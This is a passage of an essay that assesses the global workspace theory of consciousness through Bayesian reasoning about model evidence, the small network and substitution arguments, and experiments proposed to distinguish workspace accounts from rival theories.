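Some of the evidence comes from predictions made in advance. Probability theory gives no special weight to the date of a prediction, but a modeller who does not yet know the result cannot adjust the model to fit it. The 2003 paper's prediction of two groups of single-trial brain responses held up in the 2021 experiment with spoken vowels. That result is good evidence for two states, but a circuit confined to the auditory cortex could also have two states, so the result supports ignition much more than broadcasting. Other advance predictions of the theory have failed, most clearly when the Cogitate experiment did not find the second burst of prefrontal activity.

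Other evidence comes from models that explain several effects with one set of parameters. The router model, built to explain delays in doing two tasks, also produced an attentional blink without any change to the network. A false model is less likely to explain several effects this way than to fit each one separately. But rival models without a workspace have also explained several effects this way, so any support it provides is not specific to the workspace. The ST2 model used the same parameter values for nine findings about the blink, and the perceptual wink model took most of its parameters from experiments on priming.

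Anatomy constrains modellers differently, because they cannot choose how a monkey's cortex is wired. The best example is the 40-area model's successful prediction about NMDA receptors, since few models without detailed anatomy predict anything about receptors.

The receptor data support a particular account of how ignition arises, but they support the workspace theory only to the extent that its defenders would have counted the opposite result against it. The modellers said that receptor measurements could refute their mechanism without refuting the theory. By Bayes' rule, if a failed prediction would leave belief in a theory unchanged, a successful one must too, because the average of the two possible updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, has to equal the starting belief. Somebody who gives the theory a probability of 0.30, and would still do so after a failure, cannot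 consistently move to 0.50 after a success.

### The small network argument

All this evidence concerns the brain. Applying a mechanism to other systems raises a separate difficulty, which Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) set out in *Consciousness & the small network argument*:

1. A theory holds that some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of only a few neurons can have that mechanism.
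3. Such a network is not conscious.
4. Therefore, the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness.

Their example networks are very small. Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent system. Three neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven are enough for a network in which items compete and the winner settles into a stable, resonating state: three neurons compete, three provide input and one controls vigilance.

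Herzog and colleagues then consider what a theorist might add. Attention requires only an extra input from another small group of cells. Requiring a difficult cognitive task does not help, because a pocket calculator finds square roots better than most people and is presumably not conscious. Size alone does not help, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, seems no better a candidate for consciousness than a chain of three. A proposed measure of complexity can be high even in a network of nine neurons arranged in three weakly connected groups. They conclude that these features may all be necessary but that something is still missing.

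A theorist could instead accept that the tiny networks are conscious. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) takes this position for its own theory and describes a small network's consciousness as simple and limited in what it can represent, learn or do. Herzog and colleagues object that it is then unclear why a brain full of small conscious circuits has one consciousness instead of many.

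In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made this argument part of a checklist, which they applied to 13 theories. Under this checklist, a theory should explain cases in which the same kind of stimulus is sometimes consciously perceived and sometimes not, as in masking. It should answer the unfolding argument: a feedforward network can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent one, so behaviour cannot show that recurrence is needed. It should deal with small networks and large ones that contain many small ones. And it should specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

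Doerig and colleagues judge that the workspace theory meets most of their criteria. It explains masking and the attentional blink, it can define broadcasting without requiring recurrence, and it applies to any system with the right architecture. It fails on size, because two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent "workspace" already satisfy the theory, and a brain contains billions of subsystems that do. Even the immune system could count as broadcasting information. Doerig and colleagues add that a six-neuron network which reproduces the alternation between two conflicting images is a model of that alternation, not of consciousness. By the same reasoning, a network that reproduces only the attentional blink is a model of the blink, not of consciousness.

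Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the small network problem affects most functional theories because scientists reasonably prefer simple theories, which simple systems can often satisfy. Anyone who wants to add a condition has to show both that the science of consciousness gives independent grounds for it and that artificial systems fail to meet it.

The argument also depends on knowing that the small network is not conscious. As Albantakis points out, researchers can validate theories of consciousness only in beings like themselves, who can report what they experience. Nobody can check a nine-neuron network for experience, so the premise rests on an intuition, though one that most people share.

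For access, the premise is much easier to check. We can see from the wiring that two neurons that excite each other provide no information to anything that reasons or gives reports, so the argument refutes the claim that ignition is sufficient for access. It has less force against broadcasting, provided that "broadcasting" means delivery to systems that can use the content in many ways. A network that broadcast in this sense would need those systems, so it would not be so small. If somebody built one with a few hundred units, calling its information accessible would not overstate what the network could do.

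### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, raise a problem that does not depend on size. In a typical experiment, the theory uses data about a system's inner workings, such as a brain recording, to predict what the system experiences. The experimenter uses other data, usually a report, to infer what it experiences. A conflict between the two counts against the theory. Their argument then goes as follows:

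1. The two kinds of data are independent, so one could change a system's inner workings, or replace the whole system, without changing its reports.
2. The theory is at least minimally informative: for any prediction it makes, other inner workings would lead it to an incompatible prediction.
3. So for any report, there are two possible systems that give that report and for which the theory makes incompatible predictions.
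4. An experimenter infers the same experience from the same report, so at least one of the predictions conflicts with the inference.
5. Therefore, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

The one-unit model is a small example because it gives the same "seen" answers with and without the self-excitation that makes it ignite. A theory that equates consciousness with ignition must treat the two versions differently. Kleiner and Hoel consider larger substitutions, such as replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one, or a brain with a general-purpose computer programmed to give the same responses.

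A theorist could avoid the conflict by making the prediction depend entirely on what the system can report. Prediction and report could then never disagree, so no experiment could test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependence and say it arguably applies to some versions of workspace theory, in which consciousness is whatever information is globally accessible.

One objection is that a similar argument would refute theories in every science. The reply is that other sciences can usually measure both sides of a relationship. A physicist relating temperature to the motion of molecules can measure the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by another method. With consciousness, both sets of data come from the physical system, and no instrument measures the experience itself.

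Researchers could also restrict the tests to humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would rule out the behaviour of other animals as evidence, and that substitutions might exist within the human brain, for instance when magnetic stimulation changes its activity. But a substitution of this kind looks more like an ordinary experiment than a paradox. If stimulation abolished ignition and people could still report, remember and reason about a stimulus, that would be a good reason to reject ignition as the human mechanism of access.

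Researchers disagree about whether the argument applies to functional theories. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, offers a proof that no substitutions exist for a very broad class of them, using examples from neural networks and Turing machines. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for theories that base their predictions on the program a system runs. It replaces any such program with a universal substitute that computes the same function, and a theory whose predictions differ between the two programs is then false. A functional theory based only on inputs and outputs makes the same prediction for both. Workspace theory is about how information moves inside a system, so its prediction would differ for an equivalent program with no workspace, and the argument would count against it.

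This does only limited damage to accounts of access, however. If two systems could use a piece of information in all the same ways, it would be available to both, whatever was inside them. A feedforward equivalent of the brain would therefore refute the claim that only systems with ignition can have access, but not the claim that human brains provide access through ignition.

### Entry into the workspace as what "conscious" means

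Dehaene and Naccache accept something close to strict dependence, because they equate being conscious of something with its entry into the workspace. They see no reason a machine could not copy this. In their view, a conscious machine must make selected information globally available and monitor itself, for example by detecting its own errors. They think implementation details, such as neurons with long axons, are important in neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious.

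Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of felt experience to disappear once scientists explain in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. They suspect that people who think experience requires an extra ingredient are tacitly assuming something non-physical. If they are right, a small network or a substitute system could not have access without experience.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that such a view makes the theory trivial, and that Anthropic's study of its model Claude has the same fault. The study identified the model's "workspace" by searching for activity that tends to affect later words, so we should expect its contents to be reportable. The article interprets the model's apparent ignition as only a commitment to one reading of an ambiguous input. It also discusses an early analysis of open-weight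 models that did not find the clear division into input, workspace and output layers seen in one Claude model. If models that converse almost equally well have no such division, they are real examples of substitution. However, the analysis was not an exact replication, and the article does not rely heavily on it.

The charge of triviality is fair for only some of the results. The search used only the effect on words, so replacing "spider" with "ant" in the workspace might not have changed the number of legs that the model calculated, but it did. The theory as a whole also has a part that data could not refute and a part that they could. The statement that being conscious of something is having it in the workspace is a proposal about how to use a word, so no brain recording could refute it. But the theory also makes a claim about brains, which could easily be false, that information in people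 becomes available for report and reasoning through a sudden, self-sustaining change across long-range circuits.

Some of the most detailed evidence that the brain uses ignition comes from its wiring and receptors, which Dehaene and Naccache set aside when they turn to machines. Evidence about how monkeys' brains produce ignition therefore cannot do much to show that a program with a different structure is conscious, and that conclusion has to come from the definition of consciousness instead.

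### Are the matching models conscious?

Researchers use the networks' masking curves and attentional blinks to test theories of conscious access, while agreeing that the networks are not conscious. This looks like a dilemma. If matching the signatures is strong evidence of access, then a network that matches them probably has access, and anyone who says it is not conscious needs to argue for that. If matching is weak evidence, there is little reason to worry about damaging the network or switching it off, but the network is also a poor test of the theory.

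The dilemma treats two questions as one. A match can be strong evidence about how the brain works but weak evidence about what properties the network has, or the reverse. A computer simulation that correctly predicts a storm is good evidence for a theory of storms, but not evidence that the computer contains a storm.

This comparison is only partly reassuring because access, unlike wetness, consists of what a system can do with information. A simulated calculator really does calculate. Similarly, if a program makes information available for report, reasoning and control, the information really is available, even if the program is a simulation.

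Researchers can test whether an artificial network has access more directly than by looking for signatures. In people, the P3 or a sudden spread of activity is useful because nobody can trace where the information goes. In an artificial network, researchers can follow the connections, or change the information and see what else changes. After that, a masking curve adds almost no evidence. The 2003 network has no access in the full sense, since its top level sends signals only back down and the experimenters read the "report" from its firing rates. The router network can use a stimulus to select a response, which is a small part of access. The agents with four workspace slots can remember a cue, act on it and report it, and Claude can use some of its internal information in reasoning as well as in reports. If "conscious" refers to access, the claim that these systems are "not conscious" is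 therefore well supported for the 2003 network and increasingly doubtful for the others.

Inspecting a system's wiring cannot settle whether it feels anything, so inferring experience from a match requires another premise, and the leading theories differ on what that premise is. On Dehaene and Naccache's view, someone who denies that a network is conscious should be able to name the function it lacks, such as broadcasting or self-monitoring. Integrated information theory ties experience to physical cause and effect, so matching behaviour shows very little about experience, and the denial has to rest on an analysis of the hardware. Someone who accepts neither premise has no grounds for confidently asserting or denying that the network is conscious.

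Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection that also applies to signatures. Scientists have mainly used workspace theory to separate conscious from unconscious information within people. Perhaps all people share some further feature, and information in the workspace is conscious only when this feature is present. The signatures would then indicate consciousness in every human experiment but not in a network that lacks the feature. This is possible, but as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about small networks, anyone who raises the objection needs to identify the feature and give a reason to think it matters.

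If a network matches the data only weakly, it is a poor test of how access works, though better experiments can fix that. Even a perfect match would not make the network a good test of experience, because there is no independent measurement of its experience to compare with the theory. A weak match removes one reason for thinking that the network might feel something, but it doesn't show that the network feels nothing.

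### Tests that would tell the theories apart

A test is informative if its result is likely under the theory and unlikely under rival theories. Most published matches do not fully meet the second condition, and there are several ways to improve them.

Matches between model and data are stronger evidence for a theory if the model's parameters are frozen after fitting it to a single effect. This test suits the workspace theory, which explains masking, the attentional blink and inattentional blindness with one mechanism. A modeller could fit a network to each person's masking curve and then, without further changes, predict the same person's blink and visibility ratings. Suppose that a model refitted to each of three effects matches each one with a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false. Three matches raise belief in the theory from 0.30 to 0.38. With frozen parameters,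 the second and third matches become less likely, say 0.8 each if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. Three matches then raise belief from 0.30 to 0.77, entirely because the model is less likely to succeed if the theory is false.

Rival models should be tested on the same data, with the same freedom to adjust. Modellers mostly choose which findings to explain, as ST2's developers did with their nine. A fairer comparison would fit every model to the basic blink curve, then score it on conditions no modeller had used, such as a blank after the first target or a run of three targets. Predicting a few lags left out of the curve would be too easy a test, since any smooth function can fill the gaps. The score should include visibility ratings and order errors as well as accuracy, so each modeller would have to state what counts as "seen".

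Before any fitting, the modeller can also map all the patterns that a model can produce, which answers Roberts and Pashler's question about flexibility. For example, ignoring ties, there are six possible orders, from worst to best, for report of the second target at lags 1, 2 and 7. People usually do worst at lag 2 and best at lag 7. In the toy model, the first target raises the threshold for the second, and the threshold then falls steadily. Report must therefore be worst at lag 1 and best at lag 7, however large the rise and however fast the decline. The model rules out the other five orders, including the human one, so the data refute it. A model that could produce all six orders equally easily would give the human order a probability of one in six, while a model that could produce only that order would give it a probability of one. Both could fit the data perfectly, but the data would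 favour the stricter model by six to one.

Controls without the mechanism can show whether an effect depends on it. The control has to be able to do the task, because otherwise it may miss targets for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The 2003 network without feedback may not have been able to. For a trained network, a better control would have no workspace from the start and would train until it detected single targets as well as the network with a workspace. If it still showed the blink, the blink would be weak evidence for a workspace. In the one-unit model, the peak in late variability depends on the mechanism, but the curve of "seen" answers does not.

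The most valuable experiments are those for which the models predict different results. Most of the disagreements so far concern ignition or storage, whereas the distinctive claim of the workspace theory is that one event makes information available to many processes at once. To see how this could be tested, suppose that during the attentional blink people fail to name the second target on half of the trials, and fail equally often to use it in a newly learned rule, such as looking left for a vowel. If the two uses depend on separate processes that fail independently, both will fail on 25 per cent of trials and exactly one will fail on 50 per cent. If both depend on a single entry into a workspace, and nothing else goes wrong, they will always fail together, on 50 per cent of trials.

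Real results would fall between these extremes, because tiredness or a weak visual signal would also make the failures coincide. The experimenter would therefore have to compare trials with equally strong early brain responses. A single memory gate like the one in ST2 could also produce joint failures if both uses relied on memory. To distinguish the gate from the workspace, the experimenter would have to require an immediate eye movement, before the person needed to store the target. If people often looked the right way and then could not name the target, the blink would be mainly a failure of storage. If the immediate movement and the later report succeeded and failed together, a shared entry point would better explain the results.
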